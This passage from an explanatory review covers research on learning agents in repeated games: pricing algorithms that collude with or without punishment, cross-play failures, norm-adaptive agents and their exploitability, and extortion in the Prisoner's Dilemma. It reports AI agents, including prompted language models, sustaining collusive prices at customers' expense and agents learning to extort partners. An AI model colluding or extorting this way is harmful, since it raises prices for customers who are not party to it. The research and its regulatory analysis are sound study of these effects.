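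Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same calculation for the pricing agents using dynamic programming, which finds the best choice in each state by taking into account the value of the states that follow. The average gain was the 17.5% mentioned earlier, and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

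However, a single price cut was usually unprofitable. It immediately raised profit by an average of 0.035 but led to later losses worth 0.208. The agents' responses therefore discouraged the simplest deviation but not a well-planned one.

This seems to contradict the finding by Calvano and colleagues that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium along the usual path, with little room to exploit the agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible. They interpret the original test as letting an agent change one price but then returning it to its learned strategy, which may be poor away from the usual path. Their test also lets the agent improve all its later choices. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since the gain was smaller in the five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

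Agents might also sustain high prices without punishing each other. Banchio and Mantegazza describe one way this could happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). When two agents learn from the same interactions, their estimates of each action's value can become linked, which the researchers call "spontaneous coupling". If the agents are slow to discover the value of the competitive action, colluding looks better to both.

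In one of Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiments, agents that could see only their own last price kept colluding with new partners. These agents couldn't respond to a rival's price cut, so punishment can't have supported their high prices. They earned less if they kept learning after the rematch than if they stayed frozen, so they probably carried over a habit of charging high prices rather than a strategy for defending them. The result is also weaker evidence for overfitting, because hiding the rival's price prevents both punishment and overfitting.

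Frick's results with neural-network agents don't settle the dispute either. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of the final tests, but it had already been unprofitable in about 41% of tests after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, so an agent can pass this test before there is much collusion to protect. *Proximal policy optimisation*, another deep-learning method Frick tried, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but its agents charged high prices whatever their rival did.

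Economists still disagree about what to call these outcomes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that "algorithmic collusion" covers at least three related phenomena, and that researchers question how robust the collusion is even when agents learn something like reward and punishment.

The evidence against effective punishment is stronger for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents than for Q-learning in general. The researchers' calculation covers every possible strategy against a frozen rival, while the evidence from price cuts covers only one kind of deviation. But an exploitable agent can still respond to some price cuts in a way that makes them unprofitable.

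### Why do Prisoner's Dilemma policies transfer when pricing policies don't?

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a handful of states and the pricing game has 225. This difference may matter because of how the two algorithms learn.

Stastny and colleagues used a version of LOLA that calculates expected payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from sample games. Every possible state therefore affects learning, even an unlikely one, whereas a pricing agent updates only the entry it has just used.

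None of these studies tested this explanation directly, so it is an inference, and other evidence suggests that the number of states isn't the only factor. In the Coin Game, agents move around a grid and can face many more situations than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their cooperation mostly survived cross-play. The rule "collect only your own colour" applies almost everywhere on the grid, so a neural network may be able to use it in positions it has rarely seen. A small number of states doesn't guarantee success either, since tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift can fail to cooperate with each other.

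The tests also start differently. In a Prisoner's Dilemma game, two cooperative agents can cooperate from the first round and may never need to recover from a mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started their pricing agents from every possible pair of prices, almost all of which lie off the usual path. Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift each average 3 per round from a normal start, but only 2.25 across starts from all four possible previous rounds. LOLA agents might look less compatible if tested this way.

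The pricing agents also have more ways to cooperate. In the original study, two random pairs that had each settled on a single shared price would have the same price only about one time in eight. Rematches are therefore likely to start with mismatched prices, but the score of 0.138 shows that matching the price isn't enough to restore collusion.

### Experiments that are still missing

The simplest way to compare the two games would be to use one learning algorithm for both. Researchers could train Q-learning agents in a duopoly with only two prices, which is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma, then add more prices and rematch frozen agents at each step. If a lack of practice causes the failure, the loss from rematching should grow with the number of states and shrink if the agents get more practice in each state. Researchers should run the reverse test on LOLA agents, forcing one agent to defect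 and checking whether pairs from different runs recover.

Another experiment could start two agents at a price they both learned, change one agent's price for a single period, and record whether they return to the shared price. This would distinguish agents that can't find a shared price from agents that can't keep it after a small disturbance. The experiment would take little effort because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained tables.

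Poorly learned responses are harder to distinguish from sound but incompatible punishments. Researchers would need many pairs in which both agents play a best response to each other, even after a disturbance. If these agents still failed to cooperate with agents they had not trained with, poor learning could not be the cause. Only one of the 1,024 pairs met even the weaker standard of playing best responses when play starts from its usual path, so this experiment would probably require longer training or a different algorithm.

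None of the experiments described so far varies labels, welfare functions and off-path practice in the same mixed-motive game. Researchers could do this in a game with two interchangeable apple patches and two defensible ways to divide the harvest. They could randomise the patch labels, give the agents the same or different welfare functions, and start some training games from unusual positions. Trying every combination would let them measure how much of the cross-play loss each change removes and check whether some failures disappear only when two causes are removed together.

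## Training for cooperation with strangers, and its cost in exploitability

Other-Play, off-belief learning and mixed-play all help agents work with unfamiliar partners in games where everyone shares one payoff. Stastny and colleagues doubt that training can help as much in a bargaining problem. An agent that concedes more readily can cooperate with more partners, but it gives those partners a reason to demand more.

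### Agents that accept more than one norm

For Stastny and colleagues, a norm consists of the policies that comply with it, a rule for deciding whether a player has departed from it, and the punishments that follow. An amTFT(w) agent has one norm, built on the welfare function w. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what has happened in the game so far. The researchers built a simple one, amTFT(W), which takes a set W of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single function:

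1. The agent picks a function from W, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If its partner seems to be cooperating according to a different welfare function, the agent doesn't punish. It draws again from W and switches to the policy for the new function.
3. If its partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as the original algorithm would.

Suppose a utilitarian row player in Bach or Stravinsky always plays B, and the column player accepts both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function. If the column player starts with S, the two mismatch. The column player notices that its partner is following another principle and draws again from the two functions. Each draw has an even chance of producing the utilitarian function, so the column player needs two draws on average before both settle on B.

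Stastny and colleagues paired agents that accepted different sets of welfare functions and found that coordination failed only when the sets had no function in common. The other pairs came close to an efficient outcome. Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric Coin Game. A utilitarian first player had a normalised score of 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner and 0.69 with a partner that accepted both functions. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, so making one agent flexible recovered about four-fifths of the difference between mismatched and matched pairs.

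The designers still have to list the acceptable functions in advance. A longer list makes an overlap more likely, but finding it by random draws then takes longer. An agent can speed up the search by favouring the functions its partner is most likely to use. It could also favour its own preferred functions, but then it would cooperate less reliably with a partner that dislikes them.

### What a flexible agent gives away

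In the example above, the column player earns 1 per round instead of the 2 it would get from S, because it accepts two norms and its partner accepts only one. If the roles were reversed, a flexible row player would end up at S and earn 2 instead of 4.

A bargaining protocol in the working draft by Stastny and colleagues illustrates this cost. Each developer trains one policy for every welfare function it accepts. Before playing, the agents announce which functions they accept. If they accept any of the same functions, the protocol picks one of those at random, and both agents use their policies for it. Otherwise, each agent uses a default policy, which is utilitarian for the row player and inequity-averse for the column player. The table gives the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky.

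| Row player accepts \ Column player accepts | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

An agent that accepts both functions never gets 0, whatever its partner announces. But two such agents are not in equilibrium, because the row player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and the column player could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. If both do this, each gets 0.

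Choosing whether to insist on one function is therefore like playing Chicken. Let p be the probability that the column player accepts both functions rather than only the inequity-averse one. The row player expects 4p from insisting on the utilitarian function and 3p + 2(1 − p) from accepting both, so insisting is better if p is above 2/3. The column player's threshold is also 2/3. A developer's incentive to build an agent that insists therefore grows as more of the other developers build agents that accept both.

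The same protocol doesn't make an agent exploitable in a pure coordination game. If two players earn 1 each for matching on A or B, an agent that announces "A or B" earns 1 with every possible partner and can't do better by insisting on one option. This is why methods that make agents more accommodating work so well when partners follow arbitrary conventions.

The protocol also doesn't fully settle the dispute. It draws from the shared functions with equal probability, but the players may want different odds and would then have to bargain over those too. In some games, a random choice between two efficient outcomes is worse for both players, on average, than a third outcome. According to the draft, agents might do better by exchanging offers over several rounds.

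### Why the trade-off is hard to avoid

In an appendix to their later paper, Stastny and colleagues argue from the definition of equilibrium that the trade-off doesn't come from a flaw in their algorithm. Suppose two inequity-averse agents are in equilibrium at S, earning 2 each. Then no row player can earn more than 2 against that column player, or the pair would not have been in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, if two utilitarian agents are in equilibrium at B, no column player can earn more than 1 against that row player.

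When the utilitarian row player is paired with the inequity-averse column player, the row player can earn at most 2 and the column player at most 1. Every efficient outcome in this game totals at least 4, so to reach one, at least one agent has to let its partner earn more than that partner's limit. For example, a utilitarian row player might compromise so that a column player that holds out for S earns 1.5. A column player that would otherwise have accepted B and earned 1 then has a reason to hold out too.

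The limit matters most when each agent's principle favours that agent. The paper states the limit for any two principles, but the equilibrium argument doesn't support this. Suppose the row player is inequity-averse and the column player is utilitarian. The row player could switch to B for good after one mismatch and earn almost 4 per round. Being willing to switch doesn't lower its payoff, because a column player prefers S and wouldn't use that willingness to force a move to B.

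Agents can avoid this trade-off in some games that have a single obvious way to cooperate. Luo and colleagues calculated how well strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma do against an opponent that plays the best response. Tit-for-tat earned 60.2 in discounted payoffs, averaged over starting positions, and its opponent earned 57.8. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, so a tit-for-tat player can cooperate without being exploitable. Win-stay-lose-shift earned only 11.8, while its opponent earned 59.2. Better training could plausibly lead agents in this game towards tit-for-tat. In a bargaining problem, however, a tit-for-tat player still has to define cooperation, and the two sides may define it differently.

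### Simpler policies

If an agent fails because its policy is overfitted to its training partner, its designers can limit the information the policy depends on. Eschenbaum and colleagues did this by letting each pricing agent see only its own last price. With 20 prices, this reduces the number of situations an agent can distinguish from 400 to 20, and its table entries from 8,000 to 400.

The agents still colluded after the rematch at every cost level, but collusion was high only in the higher-cost settings, both before and after. They also usually returned to the same pattern from a random starting price, though they settled into short price cycles more often than agents that could see both prices.

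The experiment shows that agents that see only their own last price can learn to charge high prices. Their ability to keep charging them when matched with new rivals follows almost directly from the design. Such an agent will set the same sequence of prices against any rival, as long as it starts from the same price, though its profit may differ.

The drawback is that the agent can't defend itself. In the duopoly described earlier, a rival's most profitable undercut leaves a firm that always charges the monopoly price with 0.20 per period, less than the 0.223 it would earn from competitive pricing. A rival with the same restricted software wouldn't find this undercut, but a different kind of rival might.

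### Training with a mixed pool of partners

Designers can also train an agent with a mixture of partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues did this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator scored 2, and the cooperator lost 1.

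Each agent used a recurrent neural network, so its choices could depend on everything that had happened in the game. It played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a scripted partner. The scripted partner followed five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible pairs of actions in the previous round. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves which kind of partner it was facing. Researchers call adapting in this way "in-context learning", because the agent changes its behaviour within a game while its network stays the same.

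The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement-learning method, A2C, and with a new one that predicts how the game will continue. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up:

| Training set-up | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed partners, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed partners, identity revealed at the start | Mutual defection |
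| Only another learning agent as partner | Mutual defection |

Variety alone was therefore not enough. The agents also had to work out whom they were playing.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. They first trained an agent only against scripted partners, and it learned to find a good response to each one during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first one's adaptation. For example, suppose a player defects every third round and cooperates in the other two, but only while its partner always cooperates. The partner averages 0.33 per round, more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection, while the extorting player averages 1.33.

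When the researchers paired two agents that had learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change. The agents learned to cooperate because each was vulnerable to exploitation. An agent that knows its partner's identity from the start has less need to adapt during the game, which makes it harder to exploit but also removes the pressure that led to cooperation. Some pairs of extorting A2C agents, however, cooperated at first and later fell back into defection.

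Weis and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds but report no pairings of learning agents from different seeds. Their study shows how agents can learn to cooperate within a training run, but leaves open whether they would cooperate with agents from another run. The agents did face unfamiliar scripted partners, but often defected once they had identified one that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Practice with varied partners taught them to respond profitably to strangers, which sometimes meant exploiting them. The study also used a game in which LOLA agents from different runs already cooperate, and it did not test a bargaining problem.

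### Learning again after a rematch

An agent that keeps learning after it meets a new partner doesn't need a policy that works with everybody. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents partly recovered their lost profits by continuing to learn. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this recovery took tens of thousands of periods, and Luo and colleagues put it at roughly 40,000. If firms changed their prices every 15 minutes, as Luo and colleagues assume based on Amazon's pricing tools, 40,000 periods would take almost 14 months.

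Profit gains recovered more fully when Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents learn until their behaviour settled again. Across different combinations of costs, each firm's average profit gain ended between 0.65 and 0.88, close to the level in training. The agents relearned without random exploration. But their behaviour counted as settled only after 100,000 periods without a change, which is almost three years if prices are set every 15 minutes. The researchers consider relearning on this scale impractical in a real market.

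Simple policies can recover much faster, even when only one player adapts. If neither player learns, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift can get stuck in the three-round cycle described earlier. In an example by Luo and colleagues, the two start from mutual defection, and only the win-stay-lose-shift player updates its policy, using Q-learning. Within 80 rounds, it switches to cooperating all the time.

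An agent that keeps learning also risks exploitation, because a partner can influence what it learns. For example, the learning rule DUOS got naive learners to cooperate while it mostly defected. Tit-for-tat is a safe partner for a learner because it rewards cooperation without exploiting the learner.

Relearning limits what regulators can achieve by separating agents that collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that a new competitor, a change of partners or retraining would destroy coordination between frozen policies. But collusion could return if the firms let their software keep learning. The firms would earn lower profits until then, so a regulator that disrupted the pairings often enough might still keep prices down.

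### Agreement between developers

Developers can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a welfare function before they train their agents. In the protocol's payoff table, two agents that accept only the utilitarian function earn 4 and 1. Neither can gain by announcing something else, and the same is true of two agents that accept only the inequity-averse function. An agreement therefore doesn't have to make the agents exploitable. But the developers still prefer different functions, so they have to do the bargaining instead of the agents.

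Agreeing on a welfare function may also not be enough, because several policies can maximise it. Two developers who choose the Nash welfare function in Bach or Stravinsky might both train agents to alternate between B and S, but they would still have to agree on which comes first. In a small game, that is only one extra fact to share. In a working draft, Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to be unmanageable in complex systems, and they call for methods that capture most of the benefit while developers exchange little information.

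Developers of pricing software can coordinate on its design, such as what their agents observe, without discussing prices. They might not even need to meet. Eschenbaum and colleagues note that pricing specialists may know how their competitors work, or that an industry may come to agree on good practice. Firms might also buy their software from the same supplier.

An agreement that would be welcome between makers of self-driving cars is harmful here because customers pay the higher prices but are not party to it. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise competition authorities to watch for shared designs. The agents' behaviour in the market may show no sign of an agreement.

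### Which strategies firms would choose

Even without an agreement, firms might choose software that colludes with strangers if it were profitable. Luo and colleagues tested this by modeling the choice of software as a game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the policies by how much each earned with its training partner and against an opponent playing the best response to it. "Colluding" policies did well with their partner but badly against the best response. "Robustly colluding" policies did well against both, and "less colluding" policies earned relatively little with their partner.

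Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and the agents played for 10,000 rounds, or about three months. The researchers excluded pairs that had trained together and looked for equilibria in the firms' choices.

| Cost per unit | Choices in equilibrium | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both firms | Both choose a colluding policy with fast learning | About 70% |
| 1 for both firms | Both choose a colluding policy with fast learning 49% of the time and a robustly colluding policy 51% of the time | About 50% |
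| 1 and 0.8 | The high-cost firm mostly chooses a robustly colluding policy, and the low-cost firm mostly chooses a less colluding one, both with slow learning | Does not persist |

These results show that separately trained agents can collude within a few months if they learn quickly, and that firms may have reason to choose such agents. Fast learning protects a colluding policy because the agent can stop cooperating when a rival exploits it. A robustly colluding policy needs less of this protection and generally did better with slower learning.

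However, collusion depended on the firms' circumstances and expectations. When both firms' costs were 0.8, in one equilibrium they both chose a slow-learning policy that colluded less. When costs were unequal, the firm with lower costs had more to gain from undercutting its rival. Calvano and colleagues had found 75.9% collusion with even more unequal costs, but their agents all used the same algorithm with the same settings, and the firms couldn't choose a more competitive design.

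The agents in the table also started with optimistic estimates of future profit, as if their rival were likely to collude. When firms could choose less optimistic estimates, they did so in equilibrium and preferred robustly colluding policies, which lowered the level of collusion. The analysis assumes that each firm knows its rival's costs and pays nothing for training. A firm unsure about its rival might choose more cautiously.

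Luo and colleagues also tested language models over 50 rounds, putting written game histories in their prompts instead of training them. There were two equilibria in which both firms chose the same kind of history. In one, it was a record of play against tit-for-tat, and in the other, a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learning agent. Models with more collusive histories tended to keep colluding, or to resume colluding after a rival had exploited them. A firm could therefore make its agent more willing to collude by changing the examples in its prompt, without retraining the model.
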